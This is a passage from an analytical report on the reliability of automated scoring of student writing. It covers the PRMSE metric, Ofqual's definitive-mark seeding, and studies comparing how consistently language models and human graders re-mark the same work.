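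After allowing for how the resolved scores were made, the typical engine was about as accurate as a single grader on sets 1, 6, 7 and 8, better on set 5, and worse on sets 2, 3 and 4. This is a weaker result for the engines than the 2012 headlines suggested, but it doesn't show that graders were generally better. The estimates for sets 3 to 6 are the least certain because their scales have only four or five possible scores.

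Two of Perelman's other objections don't depend on the choice of yardstick. He says the study's most notable shortcoming is that it never defined the writing ability it was meant to measure. Graders scored sets 3 to 6 for understanding of a text rather than for writing, so a machine could do well on them without being able to judge writing. He also points out that Shermis and Hamner reported no significance tests, although nine engines, nine sets of scores and five measures gave 405 chances for a machine to look good by luck. The lack of tests matters most for claims about the best engine on each set, and less for the medians in the table.

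Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in 2013 that most of the criticisms were unsound, and that Perelman was sniping from the sidelines while others did the research. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, because the vendors had agreed to take part only if he didn't, but said that others could analyse his work further.

### Australia's national writing test

Slow marking gave the Australian authorities a reason to consider machine scoring for the writing part of NAPLAN, the national school tests. According to *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, human graders take several months to mark about 900,000 scripts, while computers could score the other online tests as pupils worked through them.

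*An evaluation of automated scoring of NAPLAN persuasive writing* is a technical report by Measurement Inc. on its own scoring engine, PEG. It found the engine equivalent to human graders on all ten of the test's marking criteria, based on QWK, correlation, and exact and adjacent agreement. It also discusses how human scoring limits the results a machine can get, and recommends that later studies include the average of the graders' scores.

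Averaging the graders' scores is a sensible way to reduce the noise in a test, but the figure for human agreement has to change as well. A study would repeat the ASAP mistake if it compared how closely a machine agrees with the average to how closely the graders agree with each other.

*Automated essay scoring and NAPLAN*, a report critical of machine marking for NAPLAN that an Australian teachers' union circulated, argues that data from the ASAP contest don't support the claim that machines matched human graders. It relies particularly on a 2016 analysis by Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang, which it describes as exhaustive. Even if that analysis is right, it covers 2012 engines scoring American essays, so it is weak evidence of how well PEG scores Australian ones.

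### Removing the graders' error

Instead of comparing the machine with noisy human scores and then making allowances, a programme can estimate how well the machine predicts true scores. The measure for this is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, trace to work by the statistician Shelby Haberman:

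PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between machine scores and true scores / variance of true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means the machine predicts every true score perfectly. A machine that gave every response the average score would get 0.

Nobody can observe the true scores, but two independent human scores for each response are enough to estimate both parts of the fraction. Here is the calculation for graders with the 60/15/25 pattern:

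1. The average squared difference between two graders' marks is 80. Each difference contains two graders' errors, so the error variance of a single mark is half of that, 40.
2. The marks have a variance of 100. Subtracting 40 leaves a true variance of 60.
3. Suppose the average squared difference between the machine's marks and one grader's is 58. Subtracting the grader's 40 leaves 18 for the machine.
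4. PRMSE is 1 − 18/60 = 0.70.

Suppose the same machine had been tested on the same essays against much more erratic graders, with an error variance of 140. The three observed figures would rise to 280, 200 and 158, but subtracting the larger error variance from the last two would again leave 60 and 18, so PRMSE would still be 0.70. If the machine's marks are scaled to minimise its error, its correlation with a single grader would fall from 0.65 to 0.46. PRMSE therefore makes it possible to compare machines that different programmes have tested against graders of different quality.

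Loukina and colleagues checked this with simulated scores for 10,000 responses. They created four groups of graders and tested one machine against pairs from each group. The correlation between graders in the same group ranged from 0.40 in the weakest group to 0.80 in the strongest. The machine's correlation with the average of two graders ranged from 0.69 with the weakest group to 0.86 with the strongest. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80.

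They then tested 25 machines of known quality against different pairs of graders, as happens when research teams use different datasets. Ranking the machines by degradation put some nearly perfect ones below some mediocre ones. Ranking them by PRMSE was consistent with their real quality.

### How many responses need two scores?

PRMSE depends on a good estimate of the graders' error, which only double-scored responses provide. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest PRMSE that Loukina and colleagues got for a single machine with different pairs of graders.

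| Correlation between graders | 100 double-scored responses | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With 100 responses and weak graders, the estimate is useless, and some values came out above 1. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-scored responses, or perhaps 500 if graders correlate above 0.65. The estimate's reliability depends on the number of double-scored responses rather than the percentage, so a large programme can double-score a small share of its total.

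The responses used to compare a machine with human graders must be a random sample. McClellan and colleagues treat this comparison as a case of scoring on two occasions, so the false drift described earlier can occur here too. If a programme includes too many responses that graders scored highly, an accurate machine will look too harsh.

The scores also need to come from a mixture of graders whose errors are independent. If one person supplied both scores, the calculation would remove only that person's occasion error. In the 60/15/25 example, it would count the grader's 15 units of personal taste as part of the true score, and a machine that predicted the real true scores perfectly would get 0.80 instead of 1. PRMSE also cannot detect a mistake that all graders make.

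### What PRMSE should a machine need?

PRMSE has no established threshold. Casabianca and colleagues looked for one by making a machine's scores less accurate for one question in an English test for schoolchildren. Pupils described a picture and got 0, 1 or 2 marks. The original PRMSE was 0.986, and the researchers lowered it by adding random noise to the scores, shifting their average or stretching their scale. They then recalculated the pupils' results for the full 32-question test and for shorter versions.

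Scoring one question badly made little difference on the full test. Even with a PRMSE of 0.46, 97 per cent of pupils received the same performance level, out of four, as they did with human scoring. The table shows the results for a 16-question version, where the badly scored question carried more weight.

| Change to the machine's scores | PRMSE | Pupils at the same level as with human scoring |
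|---|---|---|
| None | 0.986 | 98.8% |
| Random noise | 0.70 | 96.7% |
| Stretched scale | 0.68 | 98.7% |
| Shifted average | 0.66 | 92.2% |
| More random noise | 0.53 | 90.5% |

The researchers suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70, unless a programme has other evidence in the machine's favour. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would also consider how much the machine's scores contribute to the result and what is at stake for candidates. The machine in the earlier table has scores that correlate at 0.80 with the true scores, so its PRMSE is at most 0.64. It would fail this minimum whichever graders it was tested against, including those against whom it passed both older thresholds.

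But 0.70 is not a natural dividing line. The stretched and shifted scores have almost the same PRMSE, yet shifting the scores moved far more pupils to a different level than stretching them did. The experiment also covers only one question, and a programme that used machines to score several might need a higher PRMSE for each.

Casabianca and colleagues also mention a question with a PRMSE of only 0.25, although its QWK was 0.86 and the machine's average score was almost exactly right. They take this as a sign that rules for one measure don't carry over to another. But it is hard to see how both figures could describe the same scores, because a QWK of 0.86 implies a PRMSE of at least 0.72 if machine and human scores have the same average and spread. The figures may come from different samples, or the double-scored sample may have been too small. A programme that finds such a conflict should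 check its data before it rejects the machine.

### England's definitive marks

English exam boards judge their graders against a senior examiner rather than against each other. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), a report by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, describes the procedure. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some responses and give each a "definitive" mark. The board then mixes these "seeds" into graders' work, where they typically make up about 5 per cent of the items marked. Graders don't know which items are seeds and can't see the definitive mark.

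Ofqual uses the differences to estimate how likely candidates are to get the grade that definitive marking would have given them. According to its 2018 report, *Marking consistency metrics: an update*, this probability ranges from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In a 2025 reply to a parliamentary question, Ofqual said that marking is generally good and about as consistent as in other countries.

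Unlike ordinary double-scoring, a definitive mark can indicate which of two disagreeing graders is further from the true score. It also exposes any drift the graders share. A board could test a machine on the seeds too, and weak agreement among ordinary graders would then not make the machine look better.

But the method assumes that the definitive mark is right. The 2018 report acknowledges that some responses may have more than one legitimate mark, which the system doesn't capture. It calls the single definitive mark a relatively stringent test and notes that accepting other legitimate marks would raise the probabilities.

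The definitive mark may also contain error. Suppose one senior examiner sets it, and this examiner's marks have the same 60/15/25 pattern as everyone else's. If each grade covers ten marks, the shares of scripts that would get the definitive grade are as follows.

| Who marks the scripts | Share given the definitive grade |
|---|---|
| Another grader | 40% |
| The senior examiner, marking again | 49% |
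| A machine that gives every script its true score | 53% |
| A machine that has learned the senior examiner's settled views | 61% |

These percentages are for single essays and aren't comparable with Ofqual's, because a whole qualification adds up marks from many answers and much of the error cancels out. The important result is the order of the rows, in which the machine that copies the senior examiner's tastes does better than the one that gets every true score right, and both do better than the senior examiner.

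The standard would be more reliable if several senior examiners marked each seed independently. If the average of four marks set the definitive grade, the machine that gives true scores would match it 75 per cent of the time. The board could also ask senior examiners to re-mark some old seeds without seeing their first marks, which would show how much of the apparent error in a grader or a machine comes from inconsistency in the standard.

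## Are machines more consistent with themselves than people are?

Older scoring software repeats its scores exactly. Most of the language models tested in 2026 repeat theirs at least as closely as a typical human grader does, but some are far less consistent than people. A machine's consistency is weaker evidence of good marking than a person's, because many of a machine's errors recur every time.

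### Why a language model's scores can change

Early systems such as e-rater predicted human scores from features of the writing that developers had chosen by hand, as Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) explain in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*. Because an essay's features and the scoring formula don't change, the same essay always gets the same score.

A language model writes its score as text. It calculates a probability for each possible next word or number, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a model gives an essay a 60 per cent chance of a 4, a 30 per cent chance of a 3 and a 10 per cent chance of a 5, lowering the temperature raises the chance of a 4.

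| Temperature | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Chance that two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 65% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Scores can vary even at temperature zero. Work by Blackwell and colleagues, cited in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026), shows that fixing the random seed as well doesn't guarantee identical output. One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the total slightly. If two scores are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model gives.

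In an early test reported in *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions?*, Henkel, Roberts and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 mark 1,068 answers by pupils in Ghana as right or wrong, then mark them all again at temperature zero. Seven verdicts changed, giving a kappa of 0.98. That consistency would be exceptional for a person, but a fixed formula would have changed no verdicts. They suspected that the changes occurred because OpenAI was routing requests to different parts of a larger system.

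They also warned that companies regularly adjust their models, so a school using an online service may get a different grader without knowing it. Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bui and Barrot in which ChatGPT did not give the same essays similar scores at two different times. But scores can stay consistent over a long gap. AlGhamdi describes a 2024 study in which Pack and colleagues had models score 119 essays by English learners twice, at least 90 days apart, and Claude 2 reached an ICC of 0.93.

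A testing programme can guard against silent updates by running an open model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it.

### How closely do models repeat their scores?

Older models varied widely in consistency. In *Educational justice. Reliability and consistency of large language models*, Rony and Tan (2025) had six models score each of 26 student essays five times. The ICC was about 0.78 for GPT-4o mini, around 0.5 for GPT-4 and below 0.1 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even for GPT-4o mini, the repeatability coefficient was 8.5 marks, so two scores for the same essay could easily differ by several marks.

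AlGhamdi summarises two tests of ChatGPT 3.5's consistency. Zhang and colleagues got an ICC of 0.89 for 31 essays from an English test, using a new chat each time. Flodén had it grade 463 answers by master's students three times each, and 40 to 45 per cent of the letter grades changed between successive runs. These results seem to conflict but may be compatible, because letter grades can change often even when the ICC is high. AlGhamdi gives inconsistent accounts of whether Flodén started a new chat for every run, which matters because within one chat the model's input includes its earlier answers.

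The worst consistency figures come from *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), but they are poor evidence that the models were erratic. Four models each scored about 67 student essays three times. The paper measures consistency with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every run ranks the essays identically, and the values ranged from 0.00 to 0.42. Three unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.33, and a W of zero would mean that the runs tended to reverse one another's order, which random variation can't plausibly explain. Tied scores are a likelier cause, because W comes out close to zero if a model gives nearly every essay the same score and the calculation doesn't correct for ties.

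In the main study of temperature, *On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026), Xue, Xiao, Liu and Wilson had five models score short answers five times at each of two temperatures. AlGhamdi reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of scores) of 0.985 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1.

Other tests in 2026 used newer models. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) used 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematics to an AI assistant. Four models judged whether each student had met two or three criteria, repeating each judgement up to seven times. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models scored 996 short answers three times. *Improving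 Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) isn't about student work, but it had Gemma 4 rate the quality of discussion messages three times. AlGhamdi had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 15 exam papers twice.

| Source | Model | Repetition | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 runs | Fleiss's kappa 0.985 at temperature 0, 0.750 at temperature 1 |
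| *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* | DeepSeek, Qianwen, GPT | 3 runs | ICC 0.977, 0.945 and 0.935 |
| Frohn | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano | 3 to 7 runs at temperature 1 | Fleiss's kappa about 0.97, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.89 |
| AlGhamdi | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 runs, a week apart | ICC 0.96 |
| *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* | Gemma 4 31B | 3 runs | ICC 0.93 to 0.95 |

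These models all date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the newest ones may behave differently.

In the test with 996 short answers, only 36 per cent of GPT's scores matched exactly from one run to another, despite its high ICC. The average difference was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 4. DeepSeek's scores matched 72 per cent of the time.

AlGhamdi's test was closer to ordinary marking than most. The papers came from his own university course in Saudi Arabia, handwritten in Arabic and English and marked out of 20. He fixed the model version and started a fresh session for each run. Total marks changed by 0.78 on average and by 2 at most, and no student crossed a grade boundary. But for a question that asked students to draw shapes, the ICC was only 0.52, and 5 of the 15 marks stayed the same. Even on multiple-choice questions, 3 of 75 marks changed, possibly because the model misread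 crossed-out choices, as it sometimes did elsewhere in the study. With 15 papers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall ICC is 0.89 to 0.99.

Models can be much less steady on other kinds of judgement. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested models that evaluate text written by other models. On the MTBench benchmark, the steadiest model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3 per cent of cases. It was much more consistent when judging summaries, so steadiness on one task doesn't guarantee steadiness on another.

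### People and models marking the same work twice

Coefficients from different studies aren't comparable, so the better test is to have people and models mark the same work twice.

*Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) compared how consistently people and language models graded the same exam question twice. It used 30 papers chosen at random from the 73 in a final exam on object-oriented programming at a Turkish university. The question asked students to explain an idea and write code. Two people graded it, one with five semesters of experience grading the subject and the other with one. Both then graded it again without seeing their first marks. ChatGPT and Gemini also graded it twice, at different temperature settings.

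The experienced grader's average rose from 6.80 to 7.13 marks, and the other grader's fell from 9.00 to 8.77. The gap between the two graders' averages was therefore much larger than the change in either one. Aytutuldu and colleagues also report a high correlation between the experienced grader's two sets of marks.

The paper contradicts itself on whether people or models were steadier. In its results section, the two models correlated more highly with themselves at temperature zero than the experienced grader did, but its discussion describes experienced graders as highly consistent and ChatGPT as more variable. Both statements could be true if the second refers to a higher temperature, since changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 often lowered the correlation between a model's two sets of scores to between 0.6 and 0.7. The paper doesn't explain this. It also gives the delay before the human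 re-marking as one week in one place and three days in another.

The study would be too small to settle the question even if it were clearly reported. With 30 papers, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.95. Two graders are also too few to represent human graders in general, and both delays were so short that the graders may have remembered some answers.

In the same course, students submitted 185 appeals against grades that the models had given, and a language model reviewed each one along with the student's objection. It changed the grade in 137 cases, or 74 per cent, and the average grade across all the appeals rose from 22 to 34 out of 100. The students chose which grades to challenge and gave the model new arguments, so these changes aren't random variation. But they suggest that a model that repeats a score when asked the same question may still change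 it when a student objects.

A much larger comparison, *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, November 2026), used 902 answers to 12 medical exam questions in Paris. Three doctors gave each answer 0, half a mark or one mark, then graded them all again at least three months later. Several models also graded the answers twice. The table compares each grader's two sets of scores and shows how closely each agreed with the majority of the doctors' first scores.

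| Grader | QWK between own two markings | QWK with the doctors' majority score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 and 0.90 |
| Doctor 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Doctor 1 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o3 | 0.85 | 0.82 and 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.77 and 0.79 |
| Mistral Pro | 0.36 | 0.63 and 0.56 |

In Sidali and colleagues' study, no model was more consistent than the best doctor, who changed at most about 16 of the 902 scores, but Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent than the other two doctors. Their conclusion that no model surpassed the human graders in reproducibility is therefore true only of the best doctor. Mistral Pro was far less consistent than any doctor or other model. Both groups vary enough that the answer depends on which doctor and which model we compare.

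Doctor 1 agreed with the two colleagues at 0.91 and 0.92 in the first marking, but Doctor 1's own first and second markings agreed at only 0.85. The second marking may have been less careful, or the doctor's standards may have changed.

The doctors were probably more consistent than typical graders, because all three co-wrote the paper and knew they were testing their own consistency. The answers were also short, with only three possible scores. The doctors' column for majority agreement is also inflated, because each doctor's own scores helped decide the majority.

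### Why a second run is not the same as re-marking

Researchers often rerun a model within minutes or days, using the same instructions and settings. In a fresh session the model has no record of its first score, so it can't benefit from memory as a human grader can. But because little else changes between runs, the test mainly measures the randomness in how the model produces its answer.

When people re-mark scripts after several months, their marks can also change because of drift, changes in taste and a new order of scripts. A model's consistency of 0.95 over three back-to-back runs and a person's 0.75 over three months therefore don't show that the model would be steadier over a year of real marking.

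A fairer test would vary the conditions that change when schools use a model, such as the wording of the instructions and which answers the model scores together. Tang and colleagues cite several studies in which small changes in wording led to different scores. Sidali and colleagues put many students' answers into a single prompt and acknowledge that the order may have affected the scores, much as a previous script can affect a human grader. AlGhamdi's design allowed for some of this by splitting the papers among several separate copies of the model and dividing them differently in the second run.

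The model version matters most over long periods. When a company replaces a model, the school in effect has a new grader, and the old model's self-consistency is little evidence that the new one will apply the same standard. A programme could check each new version as NAEP checks new human graders, by having it mark a stored set of old answers.

Immediate repeats are still the right test for some purposes. If a school marks a whole exam in one afternoon with one model and one set of instructions, a student who wonders whether their mark was luck needs to know how much scores vary between runs that day.

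### What is consistency worth?

Consistency has some value in itself. Two students who write the same answer should get the same mark, and a consistent machine is more likely to give it to them. But Tang and colleagues point out that some older systems, which gave an essay the same score every time, rewarded length and advanced vocabulary regardless of content.

AlGhamdi reports that Xue and colleagues found no link between how consistent a model was and how accurately it scored. In Frohn's results for the models' lowest reasoning settings, the least consistent model, GPT-5.4 Nano, agreed with the human scores more closely than the two most consistent models did. Single runs of Nano reached a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.70 for GPT-5.4. With more reasoning, both of the more consistent models overtook Nano.

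Making a model more consistent can make it less accurate. When Frohn lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, Nano's agreement with the human scores fell from 0.75 to 0.56. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed, and it isn't clear why Nano's drop was so large.

A consistent machine's main weakness is that its errors don't cancel out when its scores are averaged. Suppose a machine's scores have the same total variance as the human grader's in the 60/15/25 example, and the same 60 units of true differences. Of the remaining 40 units, 35 are errors that the machine repeats and 5 are random. Two runs of the machine correlate at 0.95, compared with 0.75 for two markings by the human, but a single score from either is equally accurate. The table shows what share of the variance comes from true differences when we average several markings.

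| Markings averaged | Different human graders | Same human grader | Same machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% | 62% |
| 4 | 86% | 74% | 62% |
| 10 | 94% | 77% | 63% |

The less consistent grader gains more from repetition, because more of the error is random.

The same problem arises when an exam adds up marks from several answers. Suppose ten people each mark one of a student's ten answers, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of half a mark. The error in the total then has a standard deviation of only about 1.6 marks. If one machine marks all ten answers and takes half a mark off each because it misjudges the student's style, the student loses 5 marks, and would lose the same 5 if the machine marked the exam again.

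Tests of repeated scoring fit this pattern. Frohn took the majority verdict from up to seven runs and found no significant gain in accuracy over a single run. Frohn also reports that when Xue and colleagues took the majority verdict from five runs, agreement with human scores improved by less than 1 per cent. Combining five different models helped more, presumably because they didn't all make the same mistakes.

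Averaging repeated runs should help an erratic model more than a steady one. Mistral Pro's two runs agreed with the doctors' majority score at 0.63 and 0.56. If the runs shared nothing but the right answers, they should agree with each other at about 0.63 × 0.56, or 0.35, and the actual figure was 0.36. Nearly all of Mistral Pro's error therefore appears to have been random. If we treat QWK as a correlation, the average of five runs should agree with the majority score at about 0.85. GPT-5 was much steadier, but more of its error recurred from run to run, so averaging any number of runs would not raise its agreement above about 0.85. Sidali and colleagues ran each model only twice, so the figures for averaged runs are predictions.

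Different models can also share errors. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared people and models as judges of AI systems for global health. Each model agreed closely with its own earlier scores, with an average kappa of 0.90. Kappa was 0.53 between pairs of models, but only 0.22 between models and people. The models may have shared preferences that the people didn't, in which case adding more models would reinforce those preferences.

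Combining a machine with a person avoids some of this. In the example above, averaging one machine score with one human score raises the true share to 75 per cent, as much as adding a second human grader would, if the errors in the two scores are independent. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) found that composite scores from human and AI graders were more reliable.

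A programme can measure repeatable errors and sometimes correct them, as it can with a human grader's severity, but AlGhamdi's results suggest that this may be hard. Claude's marks averaged 0.68 above his own in one sample of 20 papers, but 1.18 above in the first run on the 15 re-marked papers. Part of the difference may come from his method, because he corrected some human and machine marks in the first sample after comparing them, but none in the second. Adjusting every mark by the same amount also can't fix an error that affects only some students, such as giving credit for keywords to those who don't understand the idea.

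### Using disagreement to find mistakes

Variation between runs can show which scores a person should check. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested a procedure for this called SURE. Three small models each scored 46 students' answers to 130 open questions and coding exercises 20 times. The most common score became the model's grade. If the 20 scores varied too much, SURE flagged the answer for a person to grade. They set the threshold for flagging using one assignment and tested it on four others.

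A single run gave marks that were substantially too low, and taking the most common of 20 scores reduced the error but did not remove it. Voting makes a model's usual score more likely to be the final one, whether or not that score is correct. It can therefore reduce a bias when the model usually scores an answer correctly but sometimes too low. Suppose an answer deserves full marks and the model gives them in 70 per cent of runs. The majority of 20 runs will be right about 95 per cent of the time. But if the model gives full marks in only 30 per cent of runs, the majority will be wrong about 95 per cent of the time.

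Scores that varied a lot between runs were more likely to be wrong, so sending those answers to people improved accuracy. It also cut human grading time by 40 to 90 per cent compared with grading everything by hand. When the researchers combined all three models, 70 to 90 per cent of students' grades fell within the range that human graders gave. The researchers simulated the human step by replacing flagged scores with marks from four human graders. Graders who know that a machine was unsure about an answer might mark it differently.

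The procedure can't catch an error that a model makes in all 20 runs. How much this matters depends on the model. In Frohn's test, if students met about half the criteria, two runs of Gemini 3 Flash would disagree with each other on roughly 2 per cent of judgements, and the model would disagree with the human graders on about 14 per cent. Most of its disagreements with people would therefore recur in every run, where the procedure would miss them. Korthals and colleagues suggest from a second analysis that large reasoning models such as GPT-5 might make human review unnecessary. A school would need to test that against human marks, including marks for a random sample of the answers that the model scored the same way every time.
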